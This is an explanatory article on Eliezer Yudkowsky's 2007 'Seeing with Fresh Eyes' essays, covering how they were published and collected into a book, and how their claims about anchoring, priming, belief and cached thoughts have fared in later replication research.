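# Yudkowsky's "Seeing with Fresh Eyes" posts of September and October 2007

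## What are the posts, and how did they become part of a book?

"Seeing with Fresh Eyes" is a group of thirteen short essays on human reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), then called the Singularity Institute. He published eleven of them as blog posts in September and October 2007. The essays are about how an early influence on a judgment, such as a number someone has just heard, a phrase everybody repeats, or the first solution proposed, can determine the judgment before the person has thought much. They are part of the Sequences, a far larger collection of essays on rationality that Yudkowsky intended partly as groundwork for his arguments about artificial intelligence.

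### A post a day

The posts first appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that the economist Robin Hanson ran in association with Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. nameandnature (2008), a reader who was working through the archives, told friends that "bias" in the title meant "systematic mistakes human minds tend to make", and that the blog aimed at self-help and social change. Yudkowsky posted there daily from August 2007 to May 2009. On a page of his own site titled *Overcoming Bias*, he recalls around a quarter of a million page views a month and calls his experiment of forcing himself to publish every day a smashing success.

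Yudkowsky explained a personal motive for the experiment in *Why I'm Blooking* on 15 September 2007: he wrote formal documents very slowly. One paper took him four months of full-time work, though he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that he spent the extra time rereading and adjusting what he had already written. A "blook" is a book edited together from blog posts. He was writing the raw material for one and collecting readers' comments along the way, but he declined to promise a book.

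In August Yudkowsky had set himself a target of one post a day, and he tried to write each in an hour or, failing that, three. He decided to keep posting while he prepared two talks for the Singularity Summit, a conference on 8 and 9 September, though this meant less sleep and exercise. He published "Anchoring and Adjustment", the earliest of the posts on bias covered here, the day before the conference. He wrote each post in a few hours to meet a daily deadline, and none is a review of the psychological literature behind it.

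The table gives the thirteen essays in the order of their publication, with the place of each in the section of the 2015 book.

| Date (UTC) | Essay | Subject | Place in book section |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2007 | The Virtue of Narrowness | Why a useful category leaves things out | 9 |
| 1 September 2007 | Stranger Than History | How absurd the present would have sounded a century ago | 7 |
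| 7 September 2007 | Anchoring and Adjustment | The pull of irrelevant numbers on estimates | 1 |
| 3 October 2007 | We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think | How seldom people leave the answer they lean towards | 11 |
| 10 October 2007 | Priming and Contamination | How stray words and ideas tilt a judgment | 2 |
| 10 October 2007 | Do We Believe Everything We're Told? | Whether hearing a claim means accepting it at first | 3 |
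| 11 October 2007 | Cached Thoughts | Answers that people store and repeat without examining them | 4 |
| 12 October 2007 | The "Outside the Box" Box | Stock ideas of what counts as creative | 5 |
| 14 October 2007 | Original Seeing | Looking at one particular thing to escape stock phrases | 6 |
| 14 October 2007 | How to Seem (and Be) Deep | Why unfamiliar views sound profound | 10 |
| 16 October 2007 | The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence | Stories in the role of evidence | 8 |
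| 17 October 2007 | Hold Off On Proposing Solutions | Discussing a problem before anyone offers an answer | 12 |
| 11 July 2008 | The Genetic Fallacy | Judging a belief by where it came from | 13 |

Two posts are dated 10 October and two are dated 14 October because of the time zone. In Californian time, Yudkowsky published the eight posts from "Priming and Contamination" to "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions" one a day from 9 to 16 October, developing a single train of thought.

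### Two ideas the posts take for granted

Yudkowsky assumed that his readers knew of the research programme on heuristics and biases, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman began in the early 1970s. A heuristic is a mental shortcut, such as judging how probable something is by how well it fits a stereotype. A bias is the systematic error that the shortcut produces, meaning that people err in the same direction instead of scattering around the right answer as they would through carelessness. Researchers usually test for a bias by asking a question with a known or calculable answer and checking whether the errors share a direction. One effect that Tversky and Kahneman described is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have just considered.

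In a stock example, people judge whether a shy stranger is more likely to be a librarian or a salesperson. Many textbooks explain that people say "librarian" because shyness fits the type, forgetting that the United States has about 75 salespeople for every librarian. The revised edition of Yudkowsky's book also used the example, and a commenter on LessWrong's announcement, *New edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"*, pointed out a missing step. The answer also depends on how many times as common shyness is among librarians as among salespeople. If that factor is *L*, the odds that the shy stranger is a librarian are *L* to 75. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of librarians and 10% of salespeople are shy. Then *L* is 6, the odds are 6 to 75, and the chance that the stranger is a librarian is about 7%. "Librarian" is the better answer only if *L* exceeds 75, which, even if every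 librarian were shy, would require fewer than one in 75 salespeople to be shy.

The textbook's verdict therefore almost certainly stands. The commenter's other point is harder to dismiss, because a person who answers "librarian" may have the head count in mind but overrate *L*, which is a different mistake from ignoring the head count. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which shortcut caused it.

The other idea came from Yudkowsky's own post *The Bottom Line* (28 September 2007), published twelve days before the October run began. He imagines two sealed boxes at auction, one of which holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp make a box somewhat more or less likely to hold the diamond. A clever arguer offers to argue for whichever box's owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of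 paper, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B, leaving out those that favour A.

Yudkowsky argues that the words at the foot of the page are evidence only of who paid more, because nothing else determined them. If the bids were unrelated to the boxes' contents, then over many such auctions the arguer's chosen box would hold the diamond no more often than chance. Arguments added later could not raise that rate, because they would change neither the written conclusion nor the diamond's location. The blue stamp is still evidence for anyone who looks at the box, but the arguer's verdict is not. A curious inquirer instead lists all the signs on both boxes and then writes down a probability, say 85% for box B. Different signs would have led the inquirer to a different figure, so the figure is evidence about where the diamond is.

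The lesson is for private thinking. A driver who hears the brakes squeal and starts looking for reasons not to replace them has already followed the rule "Never repair anything expensive", and the driver's safety depends on how good that rule is, however ingenious the reasons. Yudkowsky warns against using the idea against opponents, since "my opponent is a clever arguer" is itself a clever argument. The arguer in the parable has a motive and knows it, but the October posts concern cases with no motive, where an anchor, a familiar phrase or an early proposal fixes the bottom line without the person noticing.

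### From wiki list to book section

In 2009 the community site LessWrong split off from Overcoming Bias, and Yudkowsky moved his old posts there. Members sorted them on the site's wiki. According to Rob Bensinger's *Original Sequences*, a wiki page that preserves the older lists, about half of the essays were placed in a themed group. "Seeing with Fresh Eyes" was listed under the larger heading "How to Actually Change Your Mind", and its contents took a while to settle. One version has twelve entries. Another has fourteen: the ten posts from "Anchoring and Adjustment" to "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions", "The Genetic Fallacy", and three essays on conformity and dissent, including one on Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer.

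The book took longer than Yudkowsky had planned. In a later post, *Penguicon & Blook*, he gave himself until August 2008 to finish the long series of posts. Five years after that deadline, MIRI was still asking readers what an ebook should contain. Its September 2013 proposal, *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook*, mostly suggested minor changes. It would remove the Asch essay and "Lonely Dissent" from this sequence because they also ended the one on cults, and "The Genetic Fallacy" because it was also among the essays on metaethics. Some readers asked for chronological order instead. One suggested ordering the essays so that few of them linked to later ones.

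*Rationality: From AI to Zombies* appeared in 2015 as a single ebook of about 1,800 pages. Yudkowsky's preface to *Rationality* (2015) describes it as two years of daily posts in which he could now see "a large number of things I did completely wrong". The editors divided it into six books, and LessWrong Wiki's *How To Actually Change Your Mind* lists "Seeing with Fresh Eyes" in the second, as essays 87 to 99. "The Genetic Fallacy" stayed in the section after all, and all three conformity essays went to the next section, "Death Spirals and the Cult Attractor". The preceding section, "Against Doublethink", is about self-deception. This arrangement is tidier than the wiki's list, because it puts errors that need neither a motive nor a crowd between those that need a motive and those that need a crowd.

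The stated theme also changed. An early description of the group gave the theme as the difficulty of getting one's brain to think about something at all, instead of stopping at the first thought. The book's introduction describes *Seeing with Fresh Eyes* as about "the challenge of recognizing evidence that doesn't fit our expectations and assumptions". The early description fits the October posts better, because most of them are about people stopping too soon and have little to do with contrary evidence.

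MIRI released a revised edition in December 2018, with the first two books in print. The current LessWrong page for Yudkowsky's *Seeing with Fresh Eyes* has eleven essays and lacks "The 'Outside the Box' Box" and "How to Seem (and Be) Deep". It also places "The Virtue of Narrowness" right after "Original Seeing", which makes sense because both recommend attention to particulars. The revision is the most likely cause of these changes, because the LessWrong team planned to put the new text on the site. But MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* (2018) mentions neither missing essay. It says only that the editors added, removed and rearranged a fair number of essays, and names one large cut, all but one essay of "Against Doublethink". *New edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that the second book became shorter,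 and that the editors removed the essay on the Robbers Cave experiment because the researchers' methods and motives had turned out to be "pretty bad". Nothing suggests that the two missing essays were cut for a similar reason, so the best guess is that the editors wanted a shorter book.

### What the new order changes

Two of the thirteen essays come from outside September and October 2007. The earlier one is *The Virtue of Narrowness*, which a LessWrong notice, *[SEQ RERUN] The Virtue of Narrowness*, dates to 7 August 2007. In it, Yudkowsky argues that a category or hypothesis is useful because of what it excludes, just as a graph with a line between every two points carries no more information than a graph with no lines. Readers replied in the comments that his example of Newton supports the opposite view, since Newton's achievement was to bring the apple and the Moon under one law. One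 of them proposed treating narrowing as a tactic to use alongside broadening.

The other is *The Genetic Fallacy*, of 11 July 2008, where Yudkowsky grants that a belief's origin is not the same as its present support. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but experiments have since made the dream irrelevant. Yudkowsky holds that origins still matter when the evidence is less clear-cut. Because ideas are hard to dislodge, he advises anyone who loses trust in a source to doubt everything that came from it, without jumping to the opposite belief. He says they should be most suspicious if the source's early suggestions all still seem right.

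The essays are arranged by theme in the book, which obscures the original purpose of some of them. "The Genetic Fallacy" was a step in Yudkowsky's long argument of 2008 about the foundations of morality, and was followed the next day by "Fundamental Doubts". In the book it closes a section on first impressions and reads as general advice about tainted sources. "Anchoring and Adjustment" seems to lead straight into "Priming and Contamination", but they were posted more than a month apart. On the blog, the anchoring post ended a short run of posts on mental shortcuts. It appeared a day after the post on availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Between the anchoring and priming posts, Yudkowsky published the posts on evidence and rationalisation, including "The Bottom Line".

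"We Change Our Minds Less Often Than We Think" changed the most in meaning when it moved into the book. It was first posted five days after "The Bottom Line", among posts on arguing for a conclusion already chosen, and a reader at the time would have taken it as a report on how often people do that. The book places it directly before "Hold Off On Proposing Solutions", which presents the psychologist Norman Maier's advice to discuss a problem thoroughly before proposing solutions. There it supplies the reason for Maier's advice, because if people rarely abandon an answer, it matters a good deal when they first choose one. The book's arrangement helps new readers see this connection, but Yudkowsky's own site recommends chronological order because the posts depend heavily on one another, and that order is better for anyone who wants to see the ideas develop.

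People have kept reading the posts, often in groups. By the summer of 2011, LessWrong members were going through the old posts in order, one a day, each with a summary and a new discussion. MinibearRex (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Why I'm Blooking*, reached the post about the book on 29 August. A group in Madison took up "Seeing with Fresh Eyes" in September 2012, and an online group spent two weeks on it in September 2015. *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #37* (2025) invited newcomers and regulars to a meeting on 10 June 2025 at Lighthaven, a venue in Berkeley, California, with about twenty minutes of reading beforehand and discussion in random groups. The links for the 56th meeting, that November, included "The Genetic Fallacy". On LessWrong, "Cached Thoughts" has 255 points, compared with 92 for "Anchoring and Adjustment" and 75 for "Priming and Contamination", the two posts that rely most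 directly on laboratory experiments.

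## How do irrelevant numbers and false statements change what people believe?

The three posts on anchoring, priming and belief rely on laboratory experiments. Psychologists have since repeated many of these experiments, with very uneven results. Yudkowsky changed his explanation of anchoring less than five weeks after he first gave it.

### A wheel of fortune and a long multiplication

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below the number it showed. They then asked for an estimate. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, gives the median answers: 45% from people who had seen 65, and 25% from people who had seen 10. The two anchors were 55 points apart and the estimates 20 points apart, so more than a third of a meaningless difference found its way into the answers.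 (Today 54 of the 193 members are African, which is 28%.)

In another of their experiments, students quickly estimated the product of the numbers 1 to 8. The median guess was 512 when the numbers were listed in ascending order and 2,250 when they were listed in descending order. The true value is 40,320, so the median guesses were too low by factors of about 79 and 18. Presumably the students multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upwards from there. The first three numbers multiply to 6 in ascending order and 336 in descending order. Unlike the number on the wheel, the students worked out this starting point themselves, and it has some bearing on the answer.

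Strack and Mussweiler asked people what year Einstein first visited the United States (it was 1921). Implausible anchors, 1215 and 1992, shifted the estimates as much as the more plausible 1905 and 1939 did.

### Two explanations, and a correction overnight

In September Yudkowsky gave Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, which is that a person starts from the anchor, finds it implausible, and moves towards more plausible values until one sounds acceptable. A reader, Henry V, gave the example of someone who vaguely believes that the African share is 20% but would accept anything from 10% to 30%. This person stops at 30% when coming down from 65, and at 10% when coming up from a very low number.

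Early on 8 September, hours after the post went up, a commenter called Unnamed wrote, "You're a few years behind on this research, Eliezer." Yudkowsky had cited Strack and Mussweiler for the Einstein dates, but Unnamed explained that the point of their research was that anchoring can happen without any adjustment. According to their theory, called selective accessibility, someone asked whether the average temperature in Germany is above or below 20°C considers whether it might be about 20, and in doing so recalls things that would fit, such as hot summers. When the person then gives their own estimate, the hot summers are still the easiest things to remember, so the estimate comes out too warm. The person has answered from a one-sided sample of what they know about Germany, without adjusting step by step from 20.

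Unnamed still accepted adjustment as the explanation for some cases. In 2001 Epley and Gilovich had published the first of several papers on questions such as the boiling point of water on Mount Everest. Most people quickly think of 212°F, the figure for sea level, and know that it is too high, so they adjust downwards and tend to stop too soon. On these questions people moved further from their starting number if the researchers paid them for accuracy, warned them about anchors, or had them shake their heads while answering. None of this made a difference when the experimenter supplied the number. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people adjust from numbers they produce themselves, while selective accessibility explains the effect of numbers that others supply. By that account, adjustment explains the multiplication result but not the wheel result.

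Yudkowsky thanked Unnamed for the correction and adopted the newer account in his October post. *Priming and Contamination* (Yudkowsky, 2007) attributes most anchoring to contamination and uses adjustment to explain only the cases where people generate the starting point themselves. It cites the 2001 paper that Unnamed had listed. The September essay still describes insufficient adjustment as the current theory, so people who read only that essay won't learn that Yudkowsky later changed his explanation.

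### Does anchoring still hold up?

Anchoring has held up much better than either explanation of it. For the Many Labs project, reported in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) tested thirteen well-known effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples. Four of their questions tested anchoring by asking people to estimate the distance from San Francisco to New York, the population of Chicago, the height of Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. All four showed the effect in all 36 samples. The gap between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups ranged from 1.17 to 2.42 standard deviations, which is very large by the standards of psychology.

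In the LessWrong post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias?*, justindomke (2021) pointed out that the original researchers asked people whether Chicago's population was greater or less than the anchor, whereas Many Labs told them which it was. Being told truthfully that a city has fewer than a certain number of people gives a little information, which a sensible person might use. The Many Labs figures therefore show that anchoring is easy to reproduce, but they overstate the effect of a truly irrelevant number. The wheel of fortune is a cleaner test of that effect.

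Adirian, a reader of the October post, had raised much the same doubt in 2007, suggesting that people who know nothing about a subject might reasonably treat any number associated with the question as a weak clue. The experiments might then have little to do with well-informed people. Another reader replied that anchoring occurs even when people see the number come from a random device. Anchors also affected experts in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007). Doctors put the chance of a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, at 23% after a low anchor and 53% after a high one. Making them accountable for their judgments did not reduce the effect. But they chose the same treatments whichever anchor they had seen, so a distorted estimate need not lead to a different decision.

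The effect of random numbers on prices has been harder to settle. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that a random number affected how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated the procedure and found very weak effects for goods and none for lotteries, according to passages quoted in *Replicating anchoring effects*, a post on Jason Collins's blog. *Robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (2019), a larger analysis, pooled the earlier data with new replications and found the effect generally robust across procedures and populations. The pooled result deserves more weight than any single experiment, but it does not explain why some attempts found little or no effect.

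Yudkowsky's shopping example is his weakest evidence. He wrote that signs such as "Limit 12 per customer" have been shown to make people buy more, citing a 1998 paper by Brian Wansink, Robert Kent and Stephen Hoch. In its best-known experiment, shoppers bought about seven cans of soup each under a limit of twelve, and about half as many with no limit. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and journals have retracted more than a dozen of his papers. The retractions mostly concern later work on eating and don't refute the soup experiment, but it needs an independent replication before anyone relies on it. Even if the result is right, anchoring may not explain it. Adirian suggested that a shopper could take the limit as a sign that the price is unusually good, which would be an inference about the shop.

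### Trouble for both explanations

Selective accessibility had a good deal of support when Yudkowsky adopted it, and it gained some more later. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that an anchor should have no effect if it only calls up facts that the person would have thought of anyway, and their results fit this prediction. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not replicate an important finding from Mussweiler and Strack's earlier paper, *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*. They ran four experiments with a test they regarded as the theory's signature and a fifth with a different method. None gave any evidence for selective accessibility, though Harris and colleagues noted that anchoring itself was remarkably robust.

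Bahník then directly tested the theory's central step, that considering a high number calls to mind facts that fit it. In *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (2021), people compared something with an anchor and then named an example from its category. If the theory were right about this step, people who had considered a high anchor should also have tended to name high examples, but they did not.

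The distinction between self-generated and supplied anchors later broke down. It had rested partly on the finding that paying people for accuracy doesn't reduce anchoring when the experimenter supplies the number. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson (2010) found a simpler reason for this, which is that people often don't know in which direction to adjust from such a number. When they did know, payment made them adjust further from both supplied and self-generated anchors. This may also explain Tversky and Kahneman's report, which Yudkowsky repeats, that rewards did not reduce anchoring.

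Adjustment might seem to win by default. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, put it to a stricter test by writing it as a formula. They assume that a person moves away from the anchor in equal steps with a pause before each one, and gives up after a certain number of steps. The distance covered by time *t* is then

adjustment(*t*) = ⌊*t* / pause⌋ × step size, while *t* < number of steps × pause,

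and after that it stays at the number of steps times the step size. The brackets mean that only completed pauses count. Suppose, for illustration, that someone starts at 65%, moves five points every second and stops after four steps. This person will be at 55% after two seconds and will finish at 45%. Anyone who has to answer after two seconds should therefore give an answer closer to the anchor, and hurrying people should make anchoring stronger.

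Time pressure did not strengthen anchoring in four preregistered studies with 898 participants. (Researchers preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance.) In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either about half or twice the true length. Estimates were on average 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, and a two-minute limit made no significant difference to this gap. The test was imperfect because people with the limit said they felt no more hurried than the others, though they finished in half the time. Another study, which mostly avoided this weakness, had 368 participants estimate things such as the top speed of a house cat. Those under pressure took about four seconds per answer instead of ten. Anchoring was again strong, but no stronger under pressure. In one of the other two studies, people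 chose between two possible answers instead of typing a number, and anchoring disappeared.

Röseler and colleagues call selective accessibility falsified and would also discard the current version of insufficient adjustment, though they still expect some kind of adjustment model to succeed. "Falsified" is a strong word for a theory with some supporting results, but Yudkowsky's October account now looks no safer than the September account it replaced. Irrelevant numbers still shift people's estimates, and psychologists have no agreed explanation for why.

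### Can people resist an anchor?

Yudkowsky admitted that attempts to remove anchoring had mostly failed, and suggested two things to try. The first is to discard an implausible initial guess completely and make a new estimate, instead of adjusting the guess. He doubted that this would be enough, because people in an unpublished 1981 study still seemed to anchor when told not to. He therefore also suggested thinking briefly of an anchor that is clearly wrong in the other direction, such as a number far too small if the first was far too large.

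The nearest thing to a test of this is *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000), which found that an anchor had less influence on people who were asked to consider why it might be wrong. Unnamed cited the paper in the 2007 comment but noted that the researchers had told people what to consider for the particular question, and had not taught them a general habit and then checked whether they could apply it alone. Yudkowsky's method also differs from the one tested, because he recommends thinking of a second number rather than reasons against the first. The second number could easily become another anchor, and the two errors might not cancel out.

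Warnings do little to prevent anchoring. *What have I just done?* reports anchoring even in people's judgments of their own recent behaviour, and neither a warning nor an incentive to be accurate eliminated it. One LessWrong reader was eager to try the head-shaking, but Röseler and colleagues mention failed replications of results about what strengthens or weakens anchoring, so it is not a promising habit. A reader named Gavin made the more practical suggestion of deciding what an item is worth before looking at its price. This avoids having to correct for the anchor, but it only works for people who expect the number.

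### From a primed word to a fixed belief

In the October post, Yudkowsky related anchoring to the broader idea of priming. In a typical priming experiment, people press one button if a string of letters is a word and another if it is not. After seeing "water", they are quicker to recognise "drink" as a word. Yudkowsky found it striking that related meanings affect such a basic task. A reader, hannahelisabeth, found this less surprising, arguing that the only way to tell that "banack" isn't a word is to look for a meaning and not find one.

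Mussweiler and Strack linked priming to anchoring in an experiment. They asked some people whether the annual mean temperature in Germany is higher or lower than 5°C, and others whether it is higher or lower than 20°C, then gave them all a word-recognition task. Those given the low anchor were faster to recognise words like "cold" and "snow", and those given the high anchor were faster with "hot" and "sun". Yudkowsky took this to show that a number primes thoughts compatible with it. He then went much further, writing that any idea in someone's head primes whatever agrees with it and so ensures that it persists. That would make priming a cause of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice and favour evidence for what one already believes.

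A reader called Venu objected that an idea ought to prime everything related to it, including the evidence against it. Yudkowsky answered that an idea primes compatible information much more strongly than contrary information. He cited the earlier example of German temperatures, in which a question about 5°C primes "cold" more than "hot".

Venu had the stronger argument. "Cold" is closer in meaning to 5°C than "hot" is, so the experiment cannot separate agreement from ordinary association. The participants also weren't protecting any belief about German temperatures. Linking the result to confirmation bias would require showing that the easily recognised words bring real evidence to mind, that this lasts longer than a few seconds, and that people then give the evidence too much weight. Selective accessibility was supposed to supply the middle of that chain, but Harris and colleagues could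 not find it. There is plenty of other evidence for confirmation bias, but this experiment does not explain it well.

LessWrong's *Priming* page describes the priming literature as "heavily hit" by failed replications. Most of the failures concern claims that a slight cue changes people's opinions or behaviour, while priming's effect on word recognition remains well established. In Many Labs, Klein and colleagues tested two of the claims about opinions. In one test, some participants saw photographs containing an American flag before answering political questions. The original study had found that the flag made people more conservative by half a standard deviation, but Klein and colleagues found a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations among nearly 4,900 Americans. In the other, a faint picture of banknotes behind the questions was supposed to make people more supportive of the existing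 social system. The original study had found an effect of 0.80 standard deviations, and the replication found none.

Yudkowsky cited neither study, and his evidence about words is unaffected. But the post concludes that one quick flash of an image is enough to start confirmation bias, after which "the bottom line is already decided". This requires a brief cue to have a lasting effect on judgment, the kind of result that has repeatedly failed to replicate. Even for anchoring, a 2006 report that numbers shown too briefly to notice could influence price estimates failed to replicate when Röseler and others repeated it. Years earlier, a reader named Aryn had objected that priming "is not mind control" and that the post was overdramatic.

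### Does understanding a sentence mean believing it?

In *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?*, Yudkowsky describes two old views of what happens when someone hears a statement. Descartes thought people first understand the statement, then consider it, and only then accept or reject it. Spinoza thought that understanding a statement already involves accepting it, and that rejecting it is a later, additional step. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert realized that distracting people could test which view was right. If Descartes is right, distraction should make people worse at remembering both which statements were true and which were false. If Spinoza is right, it should interrupt only the additional step, so people should remember false statements as true but not true statements as false.

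Gilbert, Krull and Malone showed people unfamiliar statements, each labeled true or false, and interrupted them after some of the labels. The researchers later tested the participants' memory.

| Statements | Correct without interruption | Correct with interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True | 55% | 58% |
| False | 55% | 35% |

A commenter explained that people had four options: true, false, don't know, and never seen. Guessing would therefore give about 25%, not the 50% of a coin toss. The interruption did not affect memory for true statements but made memory for false ones much worse, as Spinoza's view predicts.

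In a later experiment by Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, people read crime reports aloud as the text moved across a screen, with the colour of the text showing which statements were false. The false statements made the crime sound worse for some readers and more excusable for others. Some readers in each group also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers, which distracted them. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years. The distracted readers recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and 5.83 years when they made it sound more excusable, a difference of more than five years. The other readers' averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years, a difference of one year.

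These results do not require Spinoza's explanation, that people cannot understand a sentence without believing it. A distracted reader may miss or forget the colour, and then reasonably assume that a statement in a crime report is true because most statements in crime reports are.

In the comments, Hugo Mercier, now a research director at the French research agency CNRS, pointed to "Believe It or Not", a 2005 paper by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, which he thought refuted the strongest of Gilbert's ideas. Gilbert had used supposed definitions of Hopi words, and learning that such a definition is false tells a person almost nothing. Hasson and colleagues used some statements that are informative even when false, and interrupting people no longer damaged their memory that these were false. Mercier has since written *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), and he argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours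 that people do not accept whatever they hear.

Vorms and colleagues revisited the Hopi experiment in 2022 and varied how plausible the definitions were. Interrupted participants tended to remember plausible statements as true but implausible ones as false. This is hard to reconcile with Gilbert's theory, in which people accept a statement before checking its plausibility.

*Belief: Dumb, Cold, & Cynical*, a recent philosophical paper, still defends Gilbert's view. It gathers studies in which repetition alone makes people more inclined to believe a claim, even one they know to be false. Repetition even raises the truth ratings of "The Earth is a perfect square". The paper presents automatic belief as the simplest explanation. But rating an absurd sentence slightly higher is very different from accepting it, and familiarity could raise a rating without any moment of belief. The Vorms study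 tests Gilbert's view more directly because it uses his own method, and its result counts against the "everything" in Yudkowsky's title.

Yudkowsky advised readers to be careful with unreliable sources, especially while doing something else. This advice depends only on the finding that distracted people lose track of which plausible claims were false, not on the theory itself. The critics' experiments don't contradict that finding.

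## How can people get past the first answer that comes to mind?

In *Cached Thoughts*, Yudkowsky tells of a man whose know-it-all neighbour once explained how to remove a chimney. You knock out the fireplace, wait for the bricks above to drop, knock those out, and repeat until nothing is left. Years later the man remembered the method and used it on his own chimney, and it went badly. The neighbour knew little about chimneys, and the man would probably have spotted the problem if he had stopped to think. Yudkowsky retold the story from memory because he couldn't find the original. The man later said in the comments that he had written the original for the magazine *Fine Homebuilding*.

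Yudkowsky thinks many opinions work like the chimney advice. When someone mentions death, "Death gives meaning to life" comes to mind before any thinking has happened. He also gives the example of a sceptic who concedes that evidence can't prove or disprove a religion. Yudkowsky thinks this is plainly false, because a mother who prays for her sick daughter expects the prayer to make a difference. He believes even atheists repeat the claim because they heard it somewhere and never examined it.

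### Slow neurons and borrowed opinions

Yudkowsky begins by noting that most neurons fire 10 to 20 times a second, and the fastest about 200 times. Neuroscientists have a "hundred-step rule", which limits any proposed mental operation to about a hundred steps in sequence, however many neurons work in parallel. A reader traced the rule to a 1982 paper, "Connectionist Models and Their Properties", which derives it from timing. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for each step, and people do complex things in a few hundred milliseconds, so there is time for fewer than a hundred steps. A programmer with billions of such slow processors would rely heavily on caching, or storing results to look up later instead of working them out again. Yudkowsky guesses that most human thinking consists of such lookups.

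The rule only limits fast responses, since a person who thinks for an hour at 200 steps a second has time for 720,000 steps. Slow neurons may explain why an instant answer is usually a remembered one, but they don't explain why someone with hours to think never gets any further. Caching is also only one way a brain could work with slow neurons. One reader suggested that it might instead rebuild rough versions of things from compressed memories.

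The claim about borrowed opinions does not depend on neurons being slow, because a person with much faster ones could still take a neighbour's word for something. Yudkowsky suspects that the man would have been more critical of the chimney method if he had invented it himself. People assume that whoever had an idea first has already checked it, so they don't check it themselves.

Yudkowsky gives no evidence for this, and there is some against it. In a 2016 experiment by Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, people gave reasons for their answers to reasoning problems and later judged reasons presented as another participant's, some of which were secretly their own. More than half of the people who missed the trick rejected their own argument. Yudkowsky's post on Maier, a few days later, quotes a passage saying that people become attached to solutions they have suggested. Perhaps people are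 less careful with a remark when nobody asks them to judge it, as with the chimney advice and most proverbs.

A reader who was a programmer objected to the name "cached thoughts". A computer's cache holds results that the machine has computed at least once, so they may be out of date but are almost never wrong. The man with the chimney had never worked out his method himself. The programmer thought this was closer to "cache poisoning", an attack in which someone plants false entries in a cache.

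Another reader pointed out that people also store conclusions they worked out themselves. Someone who proves Pythagoras's theorem may forget the steps by the next day and still believe the theorem, because they remember being convinced. The reader thought political opinions are hard to change for this reason, since a person who can't answer an objection assumes that whoever first persuaded them could have answered it. The definition on LessWrong's *Cached Thoughts* page includes both kinds, because it covers any belief that a person formed in the past and hasn't re-evaluated since.

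In March 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk extended the idea to people's views of themselves in a LessWrong post called "Cached Selves". They argued that people infer what they believe partly from what they remember saying and doing. Someone who makes a few agreeable remarks to fit in with a group may therefore end up sharing the group's opinions. In the best-known experiment on this effect, from 1966, Freedman and Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their lawns. Only 17% of those asked with no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small sign about safe driving two weeks before. Later studies of such two-step requests have mostly found much smaller effects. Salamon has since noted on the post that most of the priming studies probably failed to replicate. She still uses many of the post's techniques, but advises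 readers not to adopt them based on those studies.

### Who has time to check everything?

Yudkowsky says nobody can work everything out alone. A child raised by wolves could not rediscover in one lifetime what a tribe of hunter-gatherers knows. The first commenter concluded that people can follow the instruction to think in only a small fraction of cases, and proposed dividing the work. Suppose 100 people each re-examine a different set of ten beliefs, and one result in a hundred differs from the accepted answer. Together they will have checked 1,000 beliefs and have only ten surprises to share.

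The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out mistakes in the checking. If ten of the 1,000 beliefs are wrong, and the people checking make a mistake in one check out of a hundred, they will report about ten real discoveries and ten false ones. Each reported discovery then needs a second check, preferably by someone who doesn't know the first result. This is still far less work than 1,000 checks per person, and it's roughly how science is supposed to operate.

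A reader called mtraven argued that if slow brains let people reason so little from first principles, they should rely on ideas that have survived for a long time. This reader thought Yudkowsky had unintentionally made an excellent case for conservatism. Yudkowsky replied by asking where ancient wisdom came from, if not from people thinking. Another reader then pointed out that survival is itself evidence, since a custom may last because it works, even if the people who began it had bad reasons. The same reader added that some ideas survive without doing their believers any good.

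The age of a belief is therefore some evidence for it, but much weaker evidence if nobody would have noticed the belief failing. Farmers find out whether a planting date works, but people get no such feedback on the idea that death gives meaning to life. Yudkowsky doesn't say which beliefs to re-examine first, though his chimney story suggests starting with those that someone is about to act on, where a mistake would have serious consequences and a few minutes' thought would probably reveal it.

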